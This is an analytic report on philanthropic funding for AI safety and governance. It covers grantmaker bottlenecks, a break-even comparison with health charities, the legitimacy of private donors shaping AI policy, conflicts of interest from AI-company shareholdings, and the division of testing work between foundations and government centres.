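Hiring experts is difficult, and funders already take staff from each other. Michael Belinsky, who led Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July, and Manifund found no named successor by November. Sharp reports in *Building the Talent Market to Meet New Philanthropic Ambitions* that funders with AI money are also interested in people who work for non-profits and development organisations, and will pay them far more. If a health foundation began hiring for AI governance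 too, it could take staff from its own grantees.

A foundation could instead rely on advice from Coefficient, which draws up lists of suggested grants for donors who give at least $250,000 a year. But following those lists would give the field more of Coefficient's judgement, and one of the best reasons for an outsider to enter is to bring a different view.

Some established foundations already have useful expertise. A foundation that has paid for civil rights lawsuits for decades can judge a proposed lawsuit over a biased hiring algorithm without learning how to test a frontier model. Palfrey writes that before MacArthur enters a field, it asks whether the problem is meaningful and whether philanthropy is well suited to help. A board should probably also ask whether its own staff are well suited to help.

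### Is there room for more money?

Room for more funding is how much extra money a field can use before the results per dollar fall sharply. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in August 2026 alone, but it still says that staff time is the main limit on its impact and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them.

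Luke Muehlhauser, one of Coefficient's managing directors, had made a similar point in May in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). He wrote that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that hiring one fewer usually means the money sits in an account for another year. He was advertising jobs, so he had a reason to make them sound important, but Coefficient had just extended the deadline because too few people had applied.

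A commenter who sometimes recommends grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund was puzzled by this, and named five organisations that could each use another $10 million, including METR and MATS. If grantmakers were the only shortage, why hadn't Coefficient simply given them the money? Muehlhauser replied that a good group can have a funding gap for several reasons:

- It wants other funders, whose money is scarcer than Coefficient's.
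- It could do something useful with the money, but not useful enough to meet Coefficient's standard.
- It has found new uses for money since its last grant, and Coefficient can't keep checking.
- It is waiting for someone at Coefficient to look at its case.

An outside foundation can clearly help a group that wants funders other than Coefficient. If a group is only waiting for Coefficient's money, an outside grant mostly gets it funded sooner and may then replace what Coefficient would have given. Funding a group sooner still has some value, since a founder who waits six months may take another job.

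Some small projects also lack funding. Manifund reports that reviewers endorsed 91 applications to grantmaking.ai's $1 million call but only 33 received money, so the call left at least 58 endorsed projects unfunded. Funding 58 more projects at the average grant of about $30,000 would have cost less than $2 million. A large foundation could easily afford that, but it would have to review many proposals to give away a small amount of money.

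Money also can't create experts quickly. Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution, for example, supports a group led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly of UK AISI. He may well achieve more there, but a government centre has lost him, which offsets part of the field's gain. Berger told Smith that government institutes had already had trouble keeping staff.

New AI fortunes could make funding even more plentiful. Berger thinks they might add about $40 billion a year to American giving, assuming donors spend 10% of roughly $400 billion in assets each year. In the Asterisk discussion, Reich replied that wealthy people in earlier booms gave away only about 1–1.5% a year, a rate that would yield $4–6 billion. If 3% of the money went to AI safety and governance, the field would gain between $120 million and $1.2 billion a year. The lower figure would add less than a tenth to the 2026 total and the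 higher one about three-quarters, and a foundation deciding now can't know which is closer.

### Why independent money stays scarce

A field can have plenty of money and still lack donors whom its critics trust. Coefficient Giving points out that a policy group's donors affect who will listen to it, which matters much less for a charity that hands out medicine. Conservative think tanks benefit from recognisably conservative donors, and groups that work on European policy benefit from European ones. Good Ventures also turns down some grants to conservative groups.

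For these reasons, Coefficient says it can typically offer outside funders grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety spending. Coefficient was recruiting donors when it published this estimate, and its own AI giving has grown a lot since then. A foundation should ask to see the proposals before relying on the estimate.

A grant from another funder can also let a grantee accept more from Good Ventures. Suppose a think tank won't take more than half its budget from Good Ventures and has raised $2 million elsewhere. It can accept $2 million from Good Ventures, for a budget of $4 million. If Ford then gives it $1 million, it can accept another $1 million from Good Ventures, and its budget rises to $6 million. The second million is a gain only if Good Ventures would otherwise have spent it less well.

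New AI fortunes don't solve this problem, because they tie the critics' income to the success of the companies they criticise. Stan says independent scrutiny of AI is becoming a "derivative" of AI companies' valuations. Some funders take precautions. Astralis refuses the industry's money. When Coefficient invests in AI or biosecurity companies, it and Good Ventures by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that they have no financial interest in companies their policy grants might affect.

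One of the people Chen consulted suggested that losing funders in an AI crash may be fine, because safety funding would be worth much less if AI stalled. That may be true of work on future models, but people would still be using existing models, which would still need testing. A foundation with a diversified endowment would probably lose less in a crash and could keep paying for that testing.

### A break-even calculation

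Suppose a foundation moves $50 million from health programmes that save a life for every $5,000. It gives up

50,000,000 ÷ 5,000 = 10,000 lives

About 8.3 billion people are alive today. Counting only them, AI governance grants would match the health programmes if they cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by

10,000 ÷ 8,300,000,000 = 0.0000012

or 1.2 in a million. For a catastrophe that kills ten million people, the cut would have to be

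10,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.001

or 0.1 percentage point, which is about 800 times as large.

GiveWell estimates that its four top charities save a life for $3,500 to $5,500, with vitamin A supplements the cheapest and malaria nets the most expensive. These are averages for grants made between 2022 and 2024, so they mostly miss the effects of the aid cuts. *Metrics Report 2025* (2026) reports that 71% of the funds GiveWell directed that year went to other programmes. In a 2025 *New York Times* interview, quoted in the forum post *Can Bill Gates Save A Life for Under $2,000?*, Bill Gates said that his foundation normally saved lives for $2,000 or $3,000 each and was now doing so for less.

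| Cost of saving a life | Lives given up for $50m | Needed cut in the chance that everyone dies | Needed cut in the chance that ten million die |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 25,000 | 3.0 in a million | 0.25 points |
| $3,500 | 14,300 | 1.7 in a million | 0.14 points |
| $5,000 | 10,000 | 1.2 in a million | 0.10 points |
| $5,500 | 9,100 | 1.1 in a million | 0.09 points |
| $50,000 | 1,000 | 0.12 in a million | 0.01 points |

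The table counts every life equally. GiveWell's top charities mostly save young children, who might live another 60 years, while the average person alive today has perhaps 40 to 45 years left. Counting years instead of lives therefore raises the threshold AI governance must meet by a third to a half. The threshold falls enormously if future generations count too, since extinction would prevent them from being born. Some donors rely on that argument, but a donor who rejects it could still conclude that another dollar would do more in AI governance.

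Much depends on how likely extinction is. If the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is right, the $50 million in grants has to remove about one part in 3,200 of the risk. If the specialists' 3% is right, one part in 25,000 is enough. But if the risk is one in 100,000, the grants would have to remove 12% of it, which is hard to believe.

The grants are harder to justify by the smaller catastrophe alone. Suppose there is a 2% chance that AI helps cause an epidemic that kills ten million people. To match the best health programmes, the grants would have to remove a twentieth of that risk with about 3% of what the field expects to spend in 2026. A few excellent projects might manage this, but a typical one probably wouldn't. So a foundation that dismisses the risk of extinction and counts only lives saved should usually leave its money in those health programmes.

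### Why nobody can measure the effect

The needed changes in risk are far too small to observe. To detect a fall from 1% to 0.99988% by the usual statistical standards, a researcher would have to compare more than 100 billion worlds that got the grant with the same number that didn't. Even a fall from 5% to 4.9% would take about 760,000 worlds of each kind. Forecasters can't help much either, because nobody can use judgement to tell a risk of 1% from one of 0.99988%.

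A board could instead estimate the steps between a grant and a safer world. Suppose $50 million raises the chance of a strong law on AI testing by 10 percentage points, the law would remove a hundredth of the risk of extinction, and that risk is 1%. The grants then cut the risk by

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001

or 10 in a million, eight times the break-even point. But if each of the three guesses is three times too high, the true figure is 27 times smaller. That is about 0.4 in a million, and the malaria nets win easily. Reasonable people can differ by a factor of three on every one of these numbers.

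The possibility of harm also belongs in the sum. If a programme has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by 3 in a million and a 20% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected cut is

(0.6 × 3) − (0.2 × 3) = 1.2

in a million, so it just breaks even. If the chances are 50% and 30%, the expected cut is only 0.6 in a million.

The effect of another dollar also depends on how other donors react. Good Ventures funds both AI safety and malaria nets. If a health foundation moved $50 million from nets to an AI group that Good Ventures would otherwise have funded, and Good Ventures then spent its savings on nets, total funding for each field would stay the same.

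80,000 Hours says AI safety grantmakers rely mostly on rules of thumb, gut feeling, talks with colleagues and the results of similar grants. They use numbers for smaller questions, such as the chance that a bill gets through Congress. These methods are sensible for choosing between two AI grants, but they give a board very little help in choosing between AI and malaria.

### A health funder, a democracy funder and a new donor

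A health funder gives up the most by moving money to AI governance, but it doesn't have to cut its best work and should compare AI governance with its weakest programme. If that programme saves a life for every $50,000, moving $50 million gives up 1,000 lives instead of 10,000, and the break-even point falls to 0.12 in a million. A board willing to cut weak programmes should also consider moving the money to malaria nets. The best AI grants for a health funder are probably close to what it already knows, such as rules to stop people from using AI to start an epidemic, or safety standards for chatbots that give medical advice. The Gates Foundation could pay for some of this from its $1 billion AI pledge without cutting its vaccine funding.

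A foundation that supports democracy or civil rights doesn't measure most of its grants in lives saved, so the break-even table is of little use to it. It can instead compare an AI grant with its other grants by their effect on the same goal. For example, its staff know enough to judge a project on faked election videos against one on training poll workers. Berger told Smith that Coefficient doesn't spend more on American democracy partly because the cause is "not as neglected" as others. If he is right, moving some money from crowded parts of the field to AI governance would probably do more good. Switching does the least harm when a foundation is already closing programmes, as Ford is, because some grantees will lose their money whatever it decides about AI. But a democracy group that is fighting an urgent court case may have no other funder, and a board should check this before it cuts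 the grant.

A new donor has no existing grantees to disappoint, but the money could still buy malaria nets, so the break-even point is the same as for a health funder with excellent programmes. The donor's main advantage is independence. Someone whose fortune came from shipping or supermarkets can fund a policy group that doesn't want to rely on Good Ventures or Anthropic shareholders. The main disadvantage is a lack of staff, and a donor who can't find good advice may be tempted to wait. Reich suggests that unsure donors give a substantial share to GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor people, or to a charity that GiveWell recommends, instead of leaving the money in a donor-advised fund. Since many of the gaps that need independent money are small, a new donor with $50 million a year could start with perhaps $5 million for AI policy groups, give most of the rest to health, and increase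 the AI share only if the first grants turn out well.

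## Is it legitimate for private donors to shape AI policy, and can AI fortunes fund it?

Private donors have a good claim to legitimacy when they fund research, testing and training that elected governments can then use or ignore. Their claim is weaker when they pay for campaigns, or when one donor supplies most of the experts whom legislators hear. Donors who made their money from AI also have a conflict of interest. The safeguards tried so far keep some company money away from the people who check AI companies, but do much less about donors who own shares in those companies.

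### The democratic objection

Dustin Moskovitz has paid to train people who advise senators, but people who dislike his views on AI can't vote against him as they could a senator. In *Just Giving* (2018) and earlier essays, Rob Reich makes the fullest case that this lack of accountability is a problem.

Reich starts from the idea that citizens of a democracy should have an equal say. In a Boston Review essay, he called foundations "virtually by definition, the voice of plutocracy", because they turn private wealth into power over public matters. He built on an argument by the judge Richard Posner, who worried most about foundations that last for ever.

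In Stanford News' *Stanford scholar addresses the problems with philanthropy*, Reich argues that big donors deserve scrutiny rather than gratitude. He says that "no one can be unelected in a foundation" and that no competitor can put one out of business. More than 90% of America's roughly 100,000 private foundations have no website. Foundations are permanent by default, so a founder's wishes can direct money long after the founder's death. Taxpayers also subsidise them, and tax relief for giving cost the US Treasury more than $50 billion in one year.

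These criticisms apply to AI donors to different degrees. Permanence is a fair complaint about Ford, which dates from 1936, but less so about Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who intend to spend down their fortune. The complaint about tax relief is weakest where donors influence politics most directly, because they can't deduct gifts to a 501(c)(4) group that lobbies. The complaint about lack of accountability applies best. If Coefficient Giving backs a bad policy, its donors may be embarrassed, but no voter, customer or shareholder can make them stop.

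The blogger Scott Alexander mocked Reich's argument in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) by applying it to books, calling *Just Giving* itself an "unaccountable, nontransparent, and perpetual exercise of power". He has a point, since people in a free society influence each other all the time without being elected. But unlike authors, large donors can pay the salaries of a dozen congressional advisers, and they get tax deductions for their gifts. Alexander now helps to direct donors' money as an evaluator for Lightcone Commons.

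### Reich's defence of foundations

Reich would keep foundations, and Marginal Revolution's *Rob Reich on philanthropy and what foundations are good for* (2013) quotes two of his arguments for them. The first, pluralism, is that foundations can support public goods the government overlooks, so officials aren't the only ones deciding what counts as a public good. The second, discovery, is that foundations can run long, risky experiments in social policy that companies and elected officials tend to avoid.

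Pluralism is a poor defence of AI philanthropy. Even when there are many foundations, the causes they fund reflect what rich people care about, and in AI safety a single funder supplied about 70% of the money in 2025.

The discovery argument, which Reich relies on in the journal article *Repugnant to the Very Idea of a Democratic Society?*, is more promising. A company usually needs a return within a few years, and a politician needs results before the next election. A foundation can wait 20 years for a result and survive if the experiment fails. In Reich's account, the donor chooses what to try, and the public then decides through its government whether to adopt what worked.

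Other scholars, writing in Boston Review, thought this defence was incomplete. *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery* accepts only that such benefits may "somewhat" reduce the harm of plutocratic institutions. *Perpetual Giving Machines* asks whether discovery justifies a foundation that never closes. It probably doesn't, since a foundation that lasts 30 years could also run a 20-year experiment. Reich himself concedes that many foundations are too cautious to discover much.

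Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, told Smith that philanthropy should support "non-majoritarian" causes, which have a strong ethical argument behind them but neither majority support nor paying customers. His examples include global health, and he defends Coefficient's work on animal welfare in similar terms. Reich's defence covers ideas that voters might adopt once they have seen the results, but Berger's also covers ideas they may keep rejecting. That is fine for funding malaria nets, which impose nothing on American voters, but much harder to accept for AI laws, because everyone has to live under them.

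### Does AI policy work count as discovery?

Some philanthropic funding for AI governance clearly supports discovery, by testing ideas that governments can later adopt. When Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) began funding work on AI risk in 2016, few companies or governments would have paid for it, and Berger remembers people finding the interest "really weird". The safety policies that METR helped to develop are a good example, because companies tried them voluntarily before California's legislature passed a bill making a version compulsory. However, groups with philanthropic backing also helped to get the bill passed, so donors had some influence over the adoption as well as the experiment.

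RAND's drafting for Biden's executive order counts less clearly as discovery. Nobody had tested the rules on a small scale first, and Congress never voted on them, but voters had some control because an elected president signed the order and another revoked it. Advertising for or against an AI law isn't discovery at all, because it is meant to persuade people and doesn't show whether the law works.

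Reich's defence has also weakened over time. Governments now run testing centres and AI companies employ large safety teams, so a foundation can no longer claim that nobody else will do this work, only that nobody else will do it independently of governments and companies. Many AI funders also expect the technology to transform society within a few years, which leaves little time for long-term experiments. An experiment is useful to the public only if someone reports the results, so a funder who relies on Reich's defence should pay for outside evaluations, including of failed grants. AI governance has very few such evaluations.

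### The dispute over Horizon's fellows

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of the money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Politico described the fellows as part of a network that wanted Washington to focus on long-term risks. It also pointed to Open Philanthropy's links with AI companies, including Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic.

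Tim Stretton, who ran a congressional fellowship at the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, told Politico that fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. By that standard, a fellow funded by Open Philanthropy could work for a senator on farm subsidies but not on AI.

Open Philanthropy replied that it was separate from Horizon. Its spokesman said that Horizon's founders had run the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they had an organisation that could pay fellows directly. Even during that period, he said, Open Philanthropy had not played an active part in screening, training or placing fellows. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, denied that the programme existed to promote a particular policy agenda.

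Politico showed who was paying and where the fellows worked, but not that any fellow had changed a bill because a donor wanted it. Horizon has answered the charge that donors give orders well, but donors may not need to give orders to influence policy. If a fellowship attracts people who already worry about catastrophic risk, a senator with no other AI expert will hear mostly about catastrophic risk, even if every fellow is honest and works only for the senator.

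Congress is partly responsible, because in 1995 it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on science and technology. Stretton's rule would reduce donors' influence, but many offices would then have to rely on company lobbyists for technical advice. It would be better for Congress to pay for its own experts, and for offices to disclose which fellows they host and who pays them. Horizon could also help by finding donors with other priorities.

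### Attacks from the White House and OpenAI

By 2026 effective altruism, the movement behind much early AI safety funding, had become a political target. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that the Trump White House has sharply criticised the movement, focusing on its least conventional interests, such as animal welfare and comparing the value of different people's lives. Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, circulated a 2010 blog post in which Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, called an adult's death "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse than an infant's death".

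A remark about how to choose a charity is not evidence for or against an AI law. Health economists also weigh lives of different lengths, and they usually reach the opposite conclusion about infants. But the attacks can still do damage, because a Republican office may turn away a good analyst over who funds their work. A policy group with several kinds of donor is easier to defend.

In 2025 OpenAI put pressure on its critics through the courts, using Elon Musk's lawsuit over its planned restructuring to subpoena at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a sponsor of California's SB 53, said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a demand for private messages, including some to legislators. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a tiny watchdog group, said OpenAI wanted to know which journalists, congressional offices and former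 employees he had spoken to about the restructuring.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, and that OpenAI had good reason to ask who was funding its critics. Encode and the Midas Project denied that Musk was funding them. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, said publicly that the subpoenas did not seem "great".

Kwon's question about funding was reasonable. If donors' influence deserves scrutiny, that includes donors who pay for a campaign against OpenAI. But a list of donors would have answered the question. Demands for messages to legislators and the names of journalists go much further, and may frighten people out of talking to a critic. Responding to them also takes a far larger share of a small non-profit's budget than of OpenAI's. A rule that all advocacy groups must name their large donors would be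 fairer, since it would cover both OpenAI's critics and the groups its executives fund.

### Does money for catastrophic risk displace work on present harms?

Researchers who study discrimination, surveillance and working conditions have also attacked the same donors, for neglecting present harms. In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and three colleagues replied that the letter focused on imaginary dangers while companies were already harming people. Critics of Horizon cited in Politico made a similar complaint about Congress. Campos and Schiff also report criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture".

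The critics could mean that the donors take money, public attention or legislators' time from other AI problems. There is little sign that they take money. If Moskovitz had not funded AI safety, he would probably have given the money to malaria nets or animal welfare, not to a lawsuit over a biased hiring algorithm. Groups that work on present harms also have their own funders, such as Ford and MacArthur, though these foundations probably give less for AI governance than the specialised funders do.

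Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three survey experiments on public attention to AI risks with more than 10,000 people. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. These brief online experiments can't rule out a slower effect from years of well-funded advocacy.

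If concern about catastrophic AI risk crowds out other issues, it most plausibly does so by taking up legislators' time. However, Campos and Schiff write that the AI ethics movement has had "unusual success" in getting policymakers' attention, and that government documents on AI very commonly discuss ethics at length. California also legislated on both catastrophic risk and more immediate harms in 2025. Two weeks after Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which deals with catastrophic risk, he signed a law on companion chatbots, written largely to protect children. Crowding out is probably most real inside individual offices. If a senator's only AI specialist comes from a programme that attracts people worried about catastrophe, there may be nobody to write a bill on workplace surveillance.

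### Donors compared with corporate lobbyists

AI companies are no more accountable to voters than foundations are. Shareholders can remove a chief executive, but they usually do so because the company is losing money, not because the executive opposed a good law. Companies and foundations differ more in what the law allows them to do and in what they stand to gain.

| | Foundation | Rich individual | AI company |
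|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying for a bill | In effect banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Tax relief on money for lobbying | None | None | None |
| Tax relief on policy research | Yes, for the donor | If given to a charity | Yes, normally as a business cost |
| Disclosure | Lists every grant | No general duty | Reports federal lobbying, but not most policy research |
| Gains from a favourable rule | Usually little, unless it owns AI shares | Depends on investments | Often large |

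The law therefore restrains foundations more than the other two. Boston Review's *Money, Power, and Constraint*, a reply to Reich, argues that rich individuals are the "far greater oddity for democracy", because they don't have to disclose what they do and face no limits on lobbying. Tightening the rules on foundations alone might lead donors to give through LLCs or in their own names.

The objection is stronger against corporate lobbying, because a company has money at stake even when it asks for regulation, while a foundation can be wrong about licensing AI models but usually earns nothing from the result. When Anthropic explained its gift to Public First Action, the group that campaigns for AI safeguards, it said that effective governance means "more scrutiny of companies like ours". That is true of the transparency rules it supports. But in another statement on the group, Anthropic also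 supported tighter controls on chip exports and action against "distillation attacks", in which rivals train their models on the outputs of another company's models. Those policies may help national security, and they would also protect Anthropic from Chinese competitors.

However, a donor's influence may be harder to notice than a company's. A senator can see what a company wants and discount its advice, but a donor-funded fellow or think tank report seems neutral. Disclosure therefore matters at least as much for donors as for companies. This is not a reason to ask donors to withdraw, since companies would carry on lobbying with fewer people to contradict them.

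### How a stake in AI can distort giving

The contrast between donors and companies breaks down when a donor owns part of an AI company. Suppose a foundation holds $1 billion of shares in one, and a think tank asks it for $2 million to develop a licensing rule. The rule would cut the company's value by 1%, and the grant would raise its chance of becoming law by 10 percentage points. In millions of dollars, the foundation should expect to lose

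1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1

on its shares, so the grant really costs it $3 million. Its trustees don't have to be greedy to notice this. They may sincerely believe that the extra million would do more good if they spent it on vaccines.

The two largest donors in the field have been in roughly this position. Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. According to Longterm Wiki, Moskovitz and Tuna moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a non-profit vehicle in 2025. That stops them from profiting personally from the stake, but the non-profit will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

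Bass (2026), a hostile critic on the social network X, puts the stake at more than $7.7 billion by September and says it makes up most of Good Ventures' portfolio. He offers no proof in the post, but a large gain is plausible. Anthropic was worth $380 billion in February and about $1.5 trillion at its closing price on 23 November, so shares held throughout are worth roughly four times as much, before allowing for dilution from new shares. If Bass's figure is right, a rule that cut Anthropic's value by 1% would cost the vehicle $77 million, about twice Redwood Research's $36 million grant.

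Bass goes too far when he says that METR, which tests AI models, is "on Anthropic's payroll". METR told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies and their executives (*Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*). A financial stake in an AI company doesn't determine how a donor gives, either. Manifund lists speed limits, veto committees and off-switches for AI among Tallinn's priorities, and any of these could cost Anthropic a lot of money.

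Bias is hard to prove from the outside, because funders reject most proposals for ordinary reasons. Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient might equally have thought the group ineffective, or wanted to avoid controversy. Outsiders could test the accusation by comparing Coefficient's decisions on similar proposals that would help or hurt Anthropic, but funders don't publish the proposals they reject.

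Grantees may also censor themselves. In Boston Review's *Co-opting Nonprofits*, a researcher who interviewed non-profits reports that they grumbled about foundations but gave them "almost no critical feedback", because they feared losing current and future funders. A testing group that relies on Anthropic's employees for half its budget could have the same fear if it found a serious flaw in Claude. It might delay its report or soften a sentence without anyone outside the group knowing.

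Apparent conflicts of interest can weaken the work of donors and grantees even if they behave perfectly. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reports that a UN panel on AI had close links to donors who had financed companies the panel assessed. Transformer quotes a warning that critics could portray groups with such donors as "something like a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders". Transformer has a similar problem, since its main funder is Coefficient, as it disclosed in the article.

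### Giving the shares away

Coefficient expects its investments in AI and biosecurity companies to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. Since October 2026, its standard practice has been to give the shares directly to a malaria charity. According to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), this is meant to keep Coefficient's AI policy work "credibly independent". The charity has no role in AI policy, so it is a sensible recipient.

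However, the practice is only a default, so Coefficient can make exceptions, and it covers new investments but not the older stake in Anthropic. Coefficient also already gives the charity a lot of money. If the shares produced $200 million for malaria nets and Coefficient then cut its own grants for nets by $200 million, it would be as well off as if it had kept the shares. It could prevent this by promising to add the proceeds from the shares to its usual grants.

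Giving away shares doesn't remove personal ties. Open Philanthropy's former head, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic, which his wife co-founded. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", though Smith describes it as a favourite of Anthropic's executives. Under Coefficient's detailed rules, staff should politely refuse a bottle of wine from a grantee, or disclose it if they can't refuse and it is worth more than $50. Such rules can stop small bribes, but they help little when funders and company staff are friends who have agreed about AI for a decade.

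### Refusing the money

Astralis has the strictest rule among the large AI safety funders on whose money it accepts. It refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, from governments, and from political parties active in AI policy. It had still mobilised more than $60 million in 2026 by August. But as Manifund describes it, the rule doesn't mention outside investors, so a venture capitalist with a large stake in OpenAI could apparently still give. The rule also doesn't bind Astralis's partner Macroscopic, which invests in for-profit companies in the areas it cares about.

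Grantees can set their own limits on whose money they accept. METR refuses donations from AI companies and from people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, refuses gifts from leading AI companies and their employees. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from AI companies. Transformer found no published policy on gifts from leading AI companies' employees at the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI or MIRI.

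These differences will matter more once Anthropic's staff can sell their shares. Anthropic's safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Yet Karnofsky, who led the work on that policy, has pointed out that employees could become a major source of donations to possible reviewers. A reviewer that owns no Anthropic shares could still lose half its income if their price crashed. Capping the proportion of a reviewer's budget that comes from any one company's staff would address this better than a rule about shareholdings.

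If every policy group turned down AI money, many would depend even more on Coefficient, so strict rules against such money work best when donors from outside the industry are willing to replace it.

### Anthropic's bar on political spending

Anthropic has promised not to use the shares held by its Public Benefit Fund for lobbying or political giving. Without that promise, a fund that sounds charitable and is worth tens of billions of dollars could become the largest campaign donor in American politics.

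The promise doesn't cover the rest of the company's money. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February and has since doubled that. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) notes that the group has links to two super PACs, one for each party. The fund could also pay for think tanks, fellowships and policy research, since these generally don't count as lobbying. Anthropic owns the fund outright, so it also decides whether it has kept its promise.

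Even non-political gifts can create loyalty. Under its Claude Corps programme, Anthropic will give at least 400 non-profits $10,000 each, free Claude credits and a fellow whose pay it covers, according to Fortune (2026). The grants come to only about $4 million, but a charity that has built its work around Claude may hesitate to criticise Anthropic.

### Who controls the OpenAI Foundation?

The OpenAI Foundation holds about a quarter of OpenAI's shares and can appoint the company's board. In principle, this is a stronger safeguard than any of the others, because a charity can replace the people who run the business.

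When OpenAI finished its restructuring in October 2025, seven of the OpenAI Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, including its chief executive, Sam Altman. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety and security committee. Zaremba, who runs the foundation's AI resilience programme, also co-founded the company. If a group asked the foundation for money to investigate the company's models, nearly all the directors responsible for the decision would also have a duty to the company.

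The power to appoint directors may also be hard to use. In 2023 a staff revolt forced the non-profit board to reverse its dismissal of Altman (Fortune, 2026). The foundation now has another reason to avoid a fight with management, since almost all its wealth is in OpenAI shares. A safety dispute that cut the share price by 10% would cost it about $17 billion at the value in its last tax filing, or 17 times the grants it approved in the eight months to December.

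The foundation could reduce the conflict by giving its money for model testing to a committee with no links to OpenAI, in grants the foundation can't withdraw. It could also name the recipients of its resilience grants, so outsiders could check whether any of the money goes to OpenAI's critics.

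## Which tasks suit foundations, which suit government centres, and can one pay for the other?

Government centres are better suited to work that needs secret information or legal force. Groups funded by foundations are freer to criticise officials and to try ideas that no government has approved yet. Private money can support public work, as it has in Britain, but American law complicates this, and a government may respond by spending less of its own money.

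### Nine tasks compared

In the table, "foundations" includes the groups they fund, since few foundations test models or write standards themselves.

| Task | Better placed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Testing unreleased models | Either, with a slight edge for governments | METR's team tested GPT-4 before its release, and UK AISI has since tested many models early |
| Handling classified information | Governments | US nuclear weapons officials tested Claude in a classified setting |
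| Compelling disclosure | Governments, where a law gives them the power | The EU AI Office can demand a developer's documents |
| Setting standards | Governments for official standards, foundations for early drafts | California made a version of METR's safety policies compulsory |
| Criticising government | Foundations | Encode campaigned against a federal ban on enforcing state AI laws |
| Paying competitive salaries | Foundations, though AI companies pay far more | SFF's operating company advertised engineering jobs at $250,000–350,000 |
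| Acting fast | Usually foundations | About 40 people can approve SFF grants between its main rounds |
| Publishing freely | Usually foundations | METR publishes results for named models, while CAISSI has stopped doing so |
| Lasting for decades | Governments, once a law protects the body | NIST dates from 1901 |

Testing unreleased models is the hardest task to assign to either foundations or government centres. Companies decide who sees a model early, and they have given access to both government and non-profit testers. UK AISI now seems to have better access than the non-profits, and it promises recruits "priority access to top models" in *The Alignment Project*. Companies may also trust civil servants more than a small non-profit, because civil servants can face prosecution for leaking secrets.

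Governments have a much clearer advantage with classified information. To learn whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which answers would work, and much of that knowledge is secret. In 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce announced the TRAINS taskforce, which brought together experts from across the government to test models for such dangers. A foundation can pay an analyst who has a security clearance, but only the government can grant that clearance.

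Official standards have influence even when they are voluntary. A company accused of breaking Texas's AI law can defend itself by showing that it followed a NIST framework, and relying on a think tank's framework would be riskier. But NIST works by consensus, which takes time, so a non-profit can help by writing the first version and persuading a few companies to try it.

Foundation-funded groups can outbid the government for engineers but still lose them to AI companies, whose pay neither can match. Most federal salaries top out just below $200,000, far less than the top of the range that Manifund lists for the SFF jobs.

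Foundations are not always faster than government centres. SFF's fast grants have a combined budget of about $20 million, up from $4 million when they began, but its main 2026 round took five months from deadline to decision. UK AISI planned to decide on its 2025 research grants within ten weeks of the first deadline. American agencies find it harder to move quickly, because a stopgap spending law can stop them from starting a programme.

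Foundation-funded testers also face limits on what they can publish. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text. Any tester who relies on a company for access may have to accept similar terms. Groups that study only released models can avoid these terms, but their warnings come after release.

### Gifts, agency foundations and borrowed staff

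American tax law lets a private foundation give money to a government body for a public purpose. The main obstacles are on the government's side. A federal agency generally cannot add private money to its budget unless a law allows it to accept gifts, because Congress would otherwise lose control of what the agency does. The Commerce Department has such a law, so in principle it could accept a gift for CAISI. But Congress set aside "up to" $10 million for the centre's AI work in 2026, and a private gift that doubled this would look like a way around the limit.

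A foundation can't directly supplement government salaries, because a criminal statute bars outsiders from paying federal employees extra for their government work. If a tester earns $190,000 at CAISI and could earn $350,000 elsewhere, a foundation can't legally pay the $160,000 difference.

Congress has created separate non-profits to raise private money for some agencies. The best known is the CDC Foundation, which gave the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention a way to use private money in an emergency during the Covid-19 pandemic. In *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency’s AI Mandate*, the Federation of American Scientists argues that a foundation modelled on it could help the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) respond faster to AI.

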